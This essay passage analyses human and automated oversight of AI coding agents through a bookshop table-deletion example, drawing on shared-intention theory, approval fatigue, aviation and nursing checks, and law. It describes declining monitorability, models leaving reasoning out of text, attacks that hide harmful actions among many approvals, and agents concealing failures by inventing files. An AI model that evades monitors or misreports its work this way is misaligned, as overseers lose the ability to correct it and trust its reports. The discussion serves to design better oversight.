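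AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is close to the AI agent's half of Bratman's condition. Several organizations expected monitorability to decline. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' reasoning was generally easy to interpret and monitor but that this might not last. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight could deteriorate.

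Monitorability had begun to decline by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. No model that AISI had tested before had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. The argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text still holds for sufficiently long reasoning, but a model can now do much more before it has to write anything down. Choosing which tables belong to a feature may well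 be short enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still found it hard to sustain when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. The result shows that a model can leave part of its thinking out of the text when told to, but it is not evidence that the AI agents developers use are hiding their plans.

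A colleague is open enough about her plan if she describes it accurately, answers questions about it and says when it changes, even though nobody can read her mind. An AI agent could meet the same standard without showing its reasoning. But the developer would then depend more on its plans, summaries and answers, and she has less reason to trust these than those of a colleague she has known for years. The written reasoning was valuable partly because the developer could compare it with what the AI agent told her.

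She would also have to read it, which most of the developers in the interviews didn't do. Reasoning that she could easily read may count as open even if she doesn't read it, much as a note on the kitchen table is open to everyone in the house. But if the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, and only an automated monitor can get through it before the AI agent acts, then the agent's plan is open only to the monitor in any useful sense.

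Visible reasoning also can't show what the AI agent has failed to consider. At the bookshop, the agent might have explained before the 52nd prompt, clearly and accurately, that the shop had built the table for the reading lists and was dropping those lists. A developer who read this would have seen the same reasoning as her own, including the same mistake.

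## Whether an overseer should share the AI agent's intentions

Even if people and AI agents can share intentions, it may not be a good idea for overseers to do so, because an overseer who sees the work as the AI agent does may also share its mistakes. An overseer who has adopted a good plan is likely to notice when the AI agent departs from it. But if the plan itself contains the mistake, as it did at the bookshop, having adopted it may make the mistake harder to see.

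### What an overseer gains by sharing the plan

Overseeing an AI agent is comparable to monitoring in an airline cockpit, where one pilot watches while the other flies. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a review for NASA, argues that good monitoring depends on knowing where the aircraft should be, and therefore roughly what each instrument should show next, rather than on scanning the instruments in the right order. When an instrument shows something else, a skilled pilot is surprised and tries to work out why. The review recommends that the two pilots discuss their objectives so that they expect the same things. Similarly, a developer who has absorbed the six steps would notice if the AI agent started to rewrite the shop's checkout page.

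Wanting the job done properly also gives her a reason to pay attention. But an overseer can care about preventing harm without caring about the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight more motivating and satisfying could encourage that kind of care.

An overseer can answer for the result of an agent's work without sharing its intentions, so the need for someone to answer for it is not a further reason to share them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that people overseeing a system felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, when they had no meaningful choice. The paper links these feelings to two common requirements for moral responsibility, understanding the situation and causing the outcome. Neither requires a shared intention. A building inspector who certifies an unsafe staircase must answer for it,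 even though she never intended anyone to build it.

The best argument for sharing the agent's intentions is that it helps the overseer notice when the agent departs from the plan. To notice this, she needs to know the plan, but she can know it without sharing it, as a chess player can work out her opponent's plan. Shared intentions help mainly because they give the overseer and the agent reasons to tell each other what they are doing.

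### Why a check should be independent

A second check is useful if it catches what the first one missed. If the AI agent and the developer both look for conflicts with the rest of the shop, the share that gets past both of them is

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(developer misses, given that the agent missed)

Suppose the agent misses 10% of conflicts and the developer misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% get past both. But if she relies on the agent's description of the tables, she might miss 90% of the conflicts that it misses. Then 9% get past both, and her check helps very little, even if she still misses only 20% overall.

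Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study of 298 nurses in a children's hospital, who gave 3,563 doses that required a double-check. For 92.5% of these doses, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

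For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 means fewer errors), with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show whether independence helped. When double-checking was optional, errors were less likely if nurses chose to do it (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps people check better when they see a reason to, or careful nurses choose to check more often.

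Another study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, calls the required second check "performative at best". One nurse saw little point in rechecking an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and recommend that hospitals make independent checks practical and require them only in higher-risk situations. They also warn that each nurse may leave the checking to the other.

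Adding a different reviewer does not necessarily make the second review independent of the first. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that automated review would have allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, their overall refusal rate of 13.6% implies they would have refused about 16. The testers and the reviewing model shared no plan, so the most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and models.

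A participant may also have a motive to approve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager who must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness by the software that ranks them. Her two duties conflict if she can prevent unfairness only by inviting people who seem less suitable. The bookshop developer wants to finish, and a refusal at the 52nd prompt would delay her. She also wants to avoid losing data, which gives her a reason to refuse, but that reason is weaker when the damage would show up later or when another team runs the emails.

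### Taking part in order to keep control

A company might not get the benefits of sharing by assigning someone to work alongside an AI agent and watch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may not share an activity if one of them takes part for an overly manipulative reason, such as to control the other better. A safety officer who helped remove the reading lists only to watch the AI agent might therefore not share the intention to remove them.

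This is less of a problem for the developer, who wants the reading lists gone and controls the AI agent for that purpose. Control also need not be manipulative if it is open. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal is there partly to control the car, but she and the learner can still share the intention that he learn to drive. The argument does show that companies can't create a shared intention just by giving someone the job of overseer.

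### Two standards that do not require acting together

Sterz and colleagues start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They say that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
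- **Self-control:** she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she intends to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

On their account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A fitting intention doesn't have to match the system's goal. Someone overseeing university admissions software has to want to prevent unfair decisions, but doesn't have to care whether the university fills its places.

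The developer had causal power at the 52nd prompt, because a refusal would have saved the table. Her self-control is doubtful if sixty prompts were dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. But even if she read every word, she lacked epistemic access, because she didn't know the emails used the table. Her oversight was therefore ineffective against this risk, no matter how fully she shared the intention to remove the feature.

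Taken literally, the account also implies that she wasn't responsible for preventing the loss, since responsibility requires the same knowledge. That seems too generous if she could have found out by asking one question.

The second standard deals with this better. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) focuses mainly on weapons but also covers self-driving cars. It proposes two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control". Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it. Under the tracing condition, at least one of those people must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

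The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be incapable of good decisions when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, a developer who accepted "the feature's tables" without asking which tables these were could be responsible for what she didn't know at the 52nd prompt.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow in the background. The bookshop's AI agent likewise chose which tables to delete by what the shop had built them for, when it should have considered what still used them. It would have proposed the same deletion whether or not the emails needed the table. In all three versions, it failed to track the shop's reason for keeping the table, if we extend the tracking condition from moral reasons to ordinary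 business ones.

They also say that having a human in the loop is not enough, for example if the person is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They don't require a human decision for every action either. The system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's.

Two more versions of the bookshop example show that these standards don't require shared intention. In one, a database administrator has to approve every deletion. He doesn't care whether the reading lists stay, but he knows which features use each table and wants to protect the shop's data, so he refuses the deletion. In the other, the developer goes home, but the shop's engineers have set the database to reject the deletion of any table that another feature uses, and the AI agent can't override this setting.

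| Version | Interlocking plans | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reads all sixty prompts | Largely met | Fails: she doesn't know about the emails | Fails: the deletion ignores the emails |
| Developer approves only the plan | Met for the planning | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
| Developer goes home | Fails: no joint aim | Fails: nobody is overseeing | Fails for the same reason |
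| Administrator checks deletions | Fails: he doesn't intend the removal | Met | Met if he understands the AI agent and his own responsibility |
| Database rejects the deletion overnight | Fails: no joint aim | Fails: nobody is overseeing | Met for this risk if the engineers understand the rule and answer for it |

Sharing the agent's intention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for overseeing it well. Meeting the control standard also doesn't guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it. Sterz and colleagues would not call someone with such aims an effective overseer, because her intentions would not fit the role.

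### Pilots who take part and check

The monitoring pilot helps fly the aircraft and checks the pilot who is flying it. According to the guidance that Mumaw and colleagues cite, she should support the flying pilot at all times, call out deviations from the intended flight path, and intervene if necessary. Both pilots want to arrive safely, and both will suffer if they don't.

Even so, they miss many departures from procedure. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports cockpit observations from 60 airline flights, on which crews deviated from procedure 899 times and caught 18% of these deviations. The full report (NASA, 2010) explains that a single observer recorded even the most minor deviations, some of which may have been sensible, such as skipping a routine callout during a busy descent. The figure therefore doesn't mean that crews miss 82% of dangerous errors.

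Flight crews caught most wrong entries on the autopilot's control panel, but rarely noticed failures to plan for contingencies. On one flight, controllers reported that braking on the runway was only fair, and neither pilot recalculated the landing distance. This pattern fits the suggestion that sharing a plan helps people catch departures from it more than gaps in it, although a wrong setting may also be easier to see than a missing calculation.

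Rank mattered too. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those that captains made. The observer couldn't tell whether the first officers missed these deviations or noticed them and kept quiet. An overseer has the captain's advantage, since she can correct an AI agent without worrying about her career. She loses that advantage if she defers to the agent because it has read more of the code.

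Mumaw and colleagues found that monitoring pilots generally look at the same things as flying pilots, and think the two should divide their attention in a more complementary way. They also suggest that crews agree in advance on when the monitoring pilot must speak up. The pilots would still share a flight plan, but they would be less likely to overlook the same thing.

### Sharing the end and withholding assent to the means

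These findings suggest that the overseer could compromise by sharing the AI agent's goal but not agreeing to its methods until she has examined them. The developer would intend that she and the AI agent remove the reading lists, but would not yet agree to delete any particular table.

This is compatible with Bratman's theory, since people can share an intention while still arguing about the means. If the developer rejects a deletion, she can look for another way to remove the feature. But she can't treat her acceptance of the six steps as approval of every table that step five might cover.

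An aircraft's crew can share the aim of landing and still reject a particular approach. Airlines set conditions in advance for continuing an approach, such as limits on speed and rate of descent. If the approach doesn't meet them, the crew should "go around", which means climbing away and usually trying again.

Crews rarely abandon unstable approaches. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would continue about 388 of them.

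Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report a survey on why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around. Each pilot had done both in the past five years and was randomly assigned one of the two experiences to recall. Those who recalled continuing rated the instability as much less risky than those who recalled going around (2.36 compared with 4.20 on a six-point scale), and only 46% of them had discussed going around. They also reported slightly more pressure to land from colleagues, but no more from their company.

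Their memories may be unreliable, since a safe landing can make an approach seem less risky afterward. Even so, they leaned on average toward agreeing that they should not have made that choice (4.15 out of 6).

Wanting to land is only part of the explanation. Many pilots thought the conditions were unrealistic, and crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, so some of the 388 decisions to continue may have been reasonable. A couple of airlines also told the project that their crews followed the policy almost every time. People who share a goal can therefore refuse a particular way of pursuing it, but the usual record suggests that they often won't if they have to judge the risk in the moment.

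Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set compliance targets and, where possible, install automated alerts for unstable approaches, which they think could be the most effective improvement. An alert goes off no matter how much the crew wants to land. The equivalent at the bookshop would be a rule, set before the work starts, that the AI agent may delete a table only after a search finds nothing else that uses it. Sterz and colleagues also discuss having people form their own judgment before they see the system's answer. The developer could write down which tables she expects to be deleted before she reads the agent's list.

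She can't do this for everything. The nurses' double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes, and at that rate sixty prompts would take more than six hours. She has to reserve careful examination for steps that could do serious damage, and she may need someone who knows the rest of the shop to help her recognize them.

The compromise also leaves the goal unexamined. If removing the reading lists would harm customers in a way the developer hasn't considered, withholding approval from one table at a time won't lead her to ask whether the shop should remove them at all. Someone who doesn't share the goal is better placed to ask that, provided he has the authority to stop the work.

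## What the answer means for the design of oversight

If an overseer can keep control without sharing the AI agent's intentions, designers can pick the features of human cooperation that help instead of recreating all of them. Cila (2022) draws on Bratman in this way in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*. She sorts research on how people work with machines by whether it concerns commitment to the joint activity, responsiveness to each other or support for each other's part, and turns it into 11 questions for designers. She doesn't think machines should copy human partners in every respect. Some design choices help a person and an AI agent coordinate their plans, while others would protect the bookshop even if the two shared no plan.

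### Asking less often

An approval prompt lets the overseer stop a step, but reading it takes some of her attention. Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every action that reaches a chosen threshold to a person for approval. A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the threshold or if the person approves it.

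Turan assumes that the person catches every dangerous action until she has answered a certain number of prompts, which is her capacity, and then gets steadily worse. If her capacity is *C*, her chance of catching a dangerous action at prompt number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With each prompt beyond her capacity, the overseer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points, until it reaches one in five. Turan applied this to 125 actions an AI agent might take, choosing mostly hard cases. For each capacity, the safest policy was to ask the overseer about many of the actions but not all.

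| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose the bookshop developer has a capacity of 25. At the 52nd prompt, her chance of catching a dangerous command is 1 − 0.02 × 27, or 46%. If one of the sixty commands is dangerous and is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, she misses it 21% of the time. If the guard instead prompts her for only the 20 commands it rates riskiest, she stays within her capacity and misses the dangerous command only when the guard leaves it out. Prompting her less often roughly halves the risk if the guard leaves it out 10% of the time, but she would be safer answering all sixty prompts if that figure is 30%.

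Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that people tire, and that nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. The formula also overestimates how well people review when they have just started. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so cutting the number of prompts would probably help reviewers catch only some of the commands they now miss. It also wouldn't give the developer any new information, because she would still see only the name of a table even if the 52nd prompt were her first.

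Someone also has to decide which actions the agent should ask a person about. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree less or more, but no single list is likely to suit everyone. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite guidance from Singapore's government that names four reasons to ask a person: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a limit. The deletion at the bookshop is irreversible, so the agent would have a reason to ask even if nobody had thought about the emails.

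Asking for approval too often also gives attackers an opening, because they can hide a harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard requested approval for 88% of routine actions, an attack that followed 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard requested approval for 26%, the attack always failed if it followed fewer than about 100 harmless actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an untested defense. If an AI agent starts flooding reviewers with requests, the system would restrict what the agent may do or require a second person to approve, so that reviewers don't have to keep up by reading faster.

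### Letting another model decide

Automated review removes most prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs some actions without review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where the developer can usually undo a change. Most other actions, including commands that delete data, go to a reviewing model. This model first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an AI agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

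The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the AI agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations to keep the agent from persuading the reviewing model to make a bad decision. This makes the review somewhat more independent than one by a colleague who had absorbed the agent's plan. Anthropic also hides most of what the agent has read, since a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the reviewing model may have little information about the bookshop. It could recognize that a command deletes a table but have no information showing that the emails depend on that table.

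The company behind the programming tool Cursor instead lets its reviewing model open and search the project's files before it decides, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. A reviewer like this might find the email code if it looked for it, but it would also be more exposed to planted instructions.

When Claude Code's reviewing model blocks an action, the AI agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person has to approve actions manually again. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the program stops instead. This rule helps against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but it doesn't prevent a single deletion that the reviewing model wrongly allows, as in the second version of the bookshop example.

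Automated review spread quickly in 2026. Cursor made it the default for new users, and only about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Large companies could still choose, although Anthropic also planned to change their default. For some users this meant more checking, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off.

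If no person approved an action, it is less obvious whose intention it expresses. The reviewing model has no plan to remove the reading lists, and it would flag nothing if the AI agent did nothing all night. Its approval is more like a spell-checker accepting a word than a colleague agreeing to a step. The action therefore expresses the AI agent's intention, if the agent has one. It also expresses the developer's intention if it is part of something she had already decided to do, as running the tests is part of step six.

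Anthropic's instructions to the reviewing model come close to this test. They treat whatever the AI agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user intended to cancel a job, but perhaps not that one. Similarly, in the bookshop deletion, the developer accepted "the feature's tables", and the agent worked out which tables those were. A reviewer that treats her acceptance as covering the agent's choice of tables would attribute to her a decision she never made.

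Anthropic also wrote more than twenty default rules about what to block. A developer who reads these rules and then turns on automated review has adopted a policy about how the AI agent may act, but one who found it already switched on may not have. If she has not, then in Bratman's terms for institutions, Anthropic's engineers are the kernel who share the policy, and she is in the penumbra.

### A duty to speak up

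With fewer prompts, the developer depends more on the AI agent to tell her what she needs to know. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) worked out when partners must tell each other something. They imagine a convoy in which driver A leads and driver B follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realizes that he has forgotten where B lives, he has no reason to keep leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, even a considerate A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

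What the drivers lack is a joint persistent goal. In ordinary words, two participants have a joint persistent goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if

1. they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want *p*;
3. until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible or that *q* no longer holds, each keeps *p* as at least a "weak goal".

Mutual belief means that both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. A participant has a weak goal to achieve *p* if she is still trying to achieve it, or if she has privately concluded that *p* is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed. A participant who concludes this can stop working on the goal, but she takes on a commitment to tell her partner. B has to signal when he knows the way, and until he signals, A goes on assuming that B is behind him.

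The reason, *q*, matters at the bookshop when the manager decides to keep the reading lists. Removing them is still possible but now pointless. Under the definition, hearing the news doesn't release the developer from the commitment. The commitment ends only when the AI agent knows too, so she has to tell it. If the AI agent reads a message from the manager before the developer does, it has to tell her. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that people accept the extra effort of acting together because it protects them from failures and misunderstandings like these.

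Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach each other, but the AI agent can't reach a developer who is asleep. Their remark that the reason *q* can include an expiry date suggests a remedy. The developer could tell the agent that her request holds until midnight, and that after midnight it must not delete anything until she confirms that she still wants the lists gone. This helps with persistence, which failed in the overnight version.

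Today's AI agents already stop to ask questions, mostly about how to continue when they are unsure. The duty to speak up also applies when an agent is certain that the goal cannot be reached, but agents don't always report this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid a failure by inventing a file or by quietly replacing a source they could not open. They suggest testing for such concealment with tasks that nobody could complete, such as summarizing a file that the tester has deleted.

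The duty would not have prevented the loss of the table of saved books. As far as the AI agent could tell, the removal was going well and was not yet finished, impossible or pointless. The agent would have had something to report only if its goal had been to remove the reading lists while keeping everything else working, and it had seen some sign that it couldn't do both. If the database had blocked the deletion because of the emails, an agent with this wider goal would have had to tell the developer. An agent with the narrower goal could have treated the block as an obstacle to get past. Whether the agent has to report a problem like this therefore depends largely on how the goal is worded, and the developer can word it well in about a minute.

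Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, complained that the theory was too far from anything one could build. That objection is weaker now, because a developer can write the duty into an AI agent's standing instructions in one sentence. The agent may not obey, and even if it does, it isn't necessarily committed to anything. But even someone who thinks AI agents are only tools has reason to include the duty, because it serves the same purpose as a warning light on a machine.

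### Helping a person who has two jobs

The developer wants the reading lists gone, and she is also supposed to oversee their removal. Mitchell and colleagues regard this double role as a basic problem with how companies design AI agents. While pursuing her own goal, the user has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of a plan with many parts and foresee side effects. This gets harder over time because she loses practice at the work the agent does for her, which Bainbridge described as an irony of automation.

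They add that a tired developer's approvals may make matters worse, because companies often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If she approves whatever reads smoothly, and the company counts her approval as a success, training may favor plans that are easy to skim. They describe this as a possible mechanism and have not measured it. This possibility is another reason for companies not to treat a click as a sign that someone wanted the result.

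The paper is a review and doesn't report trials of its own. Its proposals come mostly from decades of research on automation and on how people use computers. Some have since been at least partly tested with AI agents.

| Proposal | What it supports | Tests on people overseeing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own decision before you see the AI agent's | Independent judgment | None reported by Mitchell and colleagues |
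| Confirm each consequential step | Power to stop the agent | Yes, as approval prompts, with mixed and often poor results |
| Set limits in advance on what the agent may do | Attention | Yes: Yan's participants with rules blocked less overall than those who got every prompt |
| Let a program check whatever needs no judgment | Attention | Yes, as automated review, which caught more than Anthropic's testers did |
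| Plant known errors to see whether the reviewer notices | Knowing whether oversight works | Partly: Anthropic used one to measure testers, not to help them improve |
| Take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs | Alertness | None reported by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Do the work regularly without AI | Knowledge and skill | None reported by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Choose an overseer who doesn't benefit from approval | Fitting intentions | None reported by Mitchell and colleagues |

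Breaks and practice help people in many kinds of work, so they would probably help here too, despite the gaps in the table. But a company that pays for them is relying on evidence from those other kinds of work.

The proposals also affect a shared intention in different ways. A developer who writes down which tables she expects to lose has to think through the plan, so her later agreement means more. Rotation brings in someone who is alert but has to learn what the job is for. An overseer who gains nothing from the removal is less likely to want it. A company can combine these, for instance by having the developer plan with the AI agent and someone else answer the few questions about deletions.

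People may like systems with deliberate friction less, and designers notice this quickly. Monitoring also has drawbacks. To spot a tired reviewer, a company would record how long she takes over each prompt and how often she disagrees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that a manager could use the data to judge her performance, and that people change their behavior to suit what their employer measures. For example, a developer who knows that someone is timing her could wait ten seconds before each click.

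Tests with planted errors are harder to fake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them, along with measures such as how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, to find out whether human approval is more than a formality. The tester blocks the planted action before it can do harm. If approval is a formality, the paper argues, the AI agent is more autonomous in practice than under the company's policy, and the company should classify it accordingly. This seems right, and it would also stop companies from claiming the benefit of a human in the loop merely because they have an approval button.

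### What rules could require

Several of these measures appear in a legal standard that Yao proposes in *Acting with AI*. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer of AI agents has taken reasonable care if the design enforces the norms that govern planning between human partners. It has four parts:

- **Constraint verification gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the AI agent must describe the action and get confirmation. This serves interlocking, because the person's plan then includes the risky step.
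- **Epistemic transparency.** When someone might rely on the agent's recommendation, the design must show how certain it is and where the information came from. This serves openness.
- **Runtime grounding.** During long or sensitive work, the agent must check from time to time that it is still doing what the user wants. This serves responsiveness.
- **Forensic logging.** The company must keep reliable records of requests, actions, permissions and approvals, so that a court can find where the work departed from what the user had authorized.

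Yao thinks existing products do part of this. Claude Code and Codex control technical risks, such as running commands or reaching the network, but a legally important step may not look technically risky. The AI agent in the Davos case agreed, just by sending messages, that its user would pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship.

Users can also choose to give up some of these checks. If a user knowingly switches on an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning, Yao would let a court assign that user more of the blame. The choice would not excuse every design, because a user who lets an agent send replies has not given it permission to defame somebody. The argument matters more now that automated review is often the default, since a user who never chose it has hardly given an informed waiver.

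A weakness of the standard is that a company could build all four parts and still get sixty reflexive clicks. Yao prefers to ask whether specific features exist because judges can verify that without expertise in machine learning. A court could also check whether the features work by looking at how many planted errors overseers catch.

Binding law is less specific. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These requirements cover what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and some of what they call epistemic access,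 but they don't require the person to share a goal with the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since a developer can know that people click without reading and still do it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks describe what overseers should be able to do, with little on whether they realistically can. One provision goes further and requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a high-risk system identifies someone from biometric data. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that they must do so separately, so it isn't enough for one to countersign the other's decision. Nearly all of the nurses' double-checks lacked this independence. Some uses in policing and border control are exempt from the requirement.

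These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. Even then, an AI agent that edits a bookshop's website would probably not count as high-risk. For most developers in this debate, good oversight will therefore depend on what they and their suppliers choose to build.

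### The 52nd action as a real question

At the bookshop, the developer could ask the AI agent to remove the reading lists and keep everything else working, then write down the tables she expects to lose before she sees its plan. Step five of the plan would have to list tables by name, and she would notice that the saved books are on the agent's list but not on hers. She may well decide that she had forgotten them.

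Of the sixty actions, suppose that four delete tables and one publishes the new version. The other 55 run without a prompt, under automated review where they need it. For each deletion, a separate program searches the shop's code for the table's name and checks the database's own records of what has used the table lately. The AI agent doesn't do this check, because it has already formed a view about what the table is for. When the 52nd action comes up, it is the fourth question the developer has had to answer, and it reads:

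> Do you want to delete the table of saved books? The stock emails used it at 6:00 this morning and will stop without it. You can keep the table, move the emails to a new table first, or pass this question to whoever runs the emails.

No answer is preselected, and there is no button marked "approve". She has to choose what will happen to the emails, which she can't do without understanding that they are at stake. If she chooses to delete the table anyway, her answer applies only to this table.

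Suppose she keeps the table. The AI agent drops the deletion and changes the rest of its work to match. She has settled a detail that mattered to her, and the agent has made her decision part of its own plan. This is what Bratman means by meshing sub-plans, and it took one question. If she instead passes the question to a colleague who runs the emails, he can protect the table without caring what happens to the reading lists, and the shop is just as safe even though he and the agent share no intention.

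The check could still miss a program that runs once a year, since it might not appear in recent records and its code might be somewhere nobody searched. So the AI agent could rename a table and wait a month before deleting it. Anything that still needed the table would fail, but someone could restore the old name in a minute. Bengio and colleagues describe similar proposals to let people reverse an agent's actions as a group. Prompts about reversible steps also matter less, so the overseer can give more attention to irreversible ones.

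In the overnight version, the developer isn't there to answer. The AI agent leaves the table alone, finishes whatever doesn't depend on it, and puts the question at the top of the summary she opens in the morning. Waiting means that the shop spends one more night storing a table it may not need.
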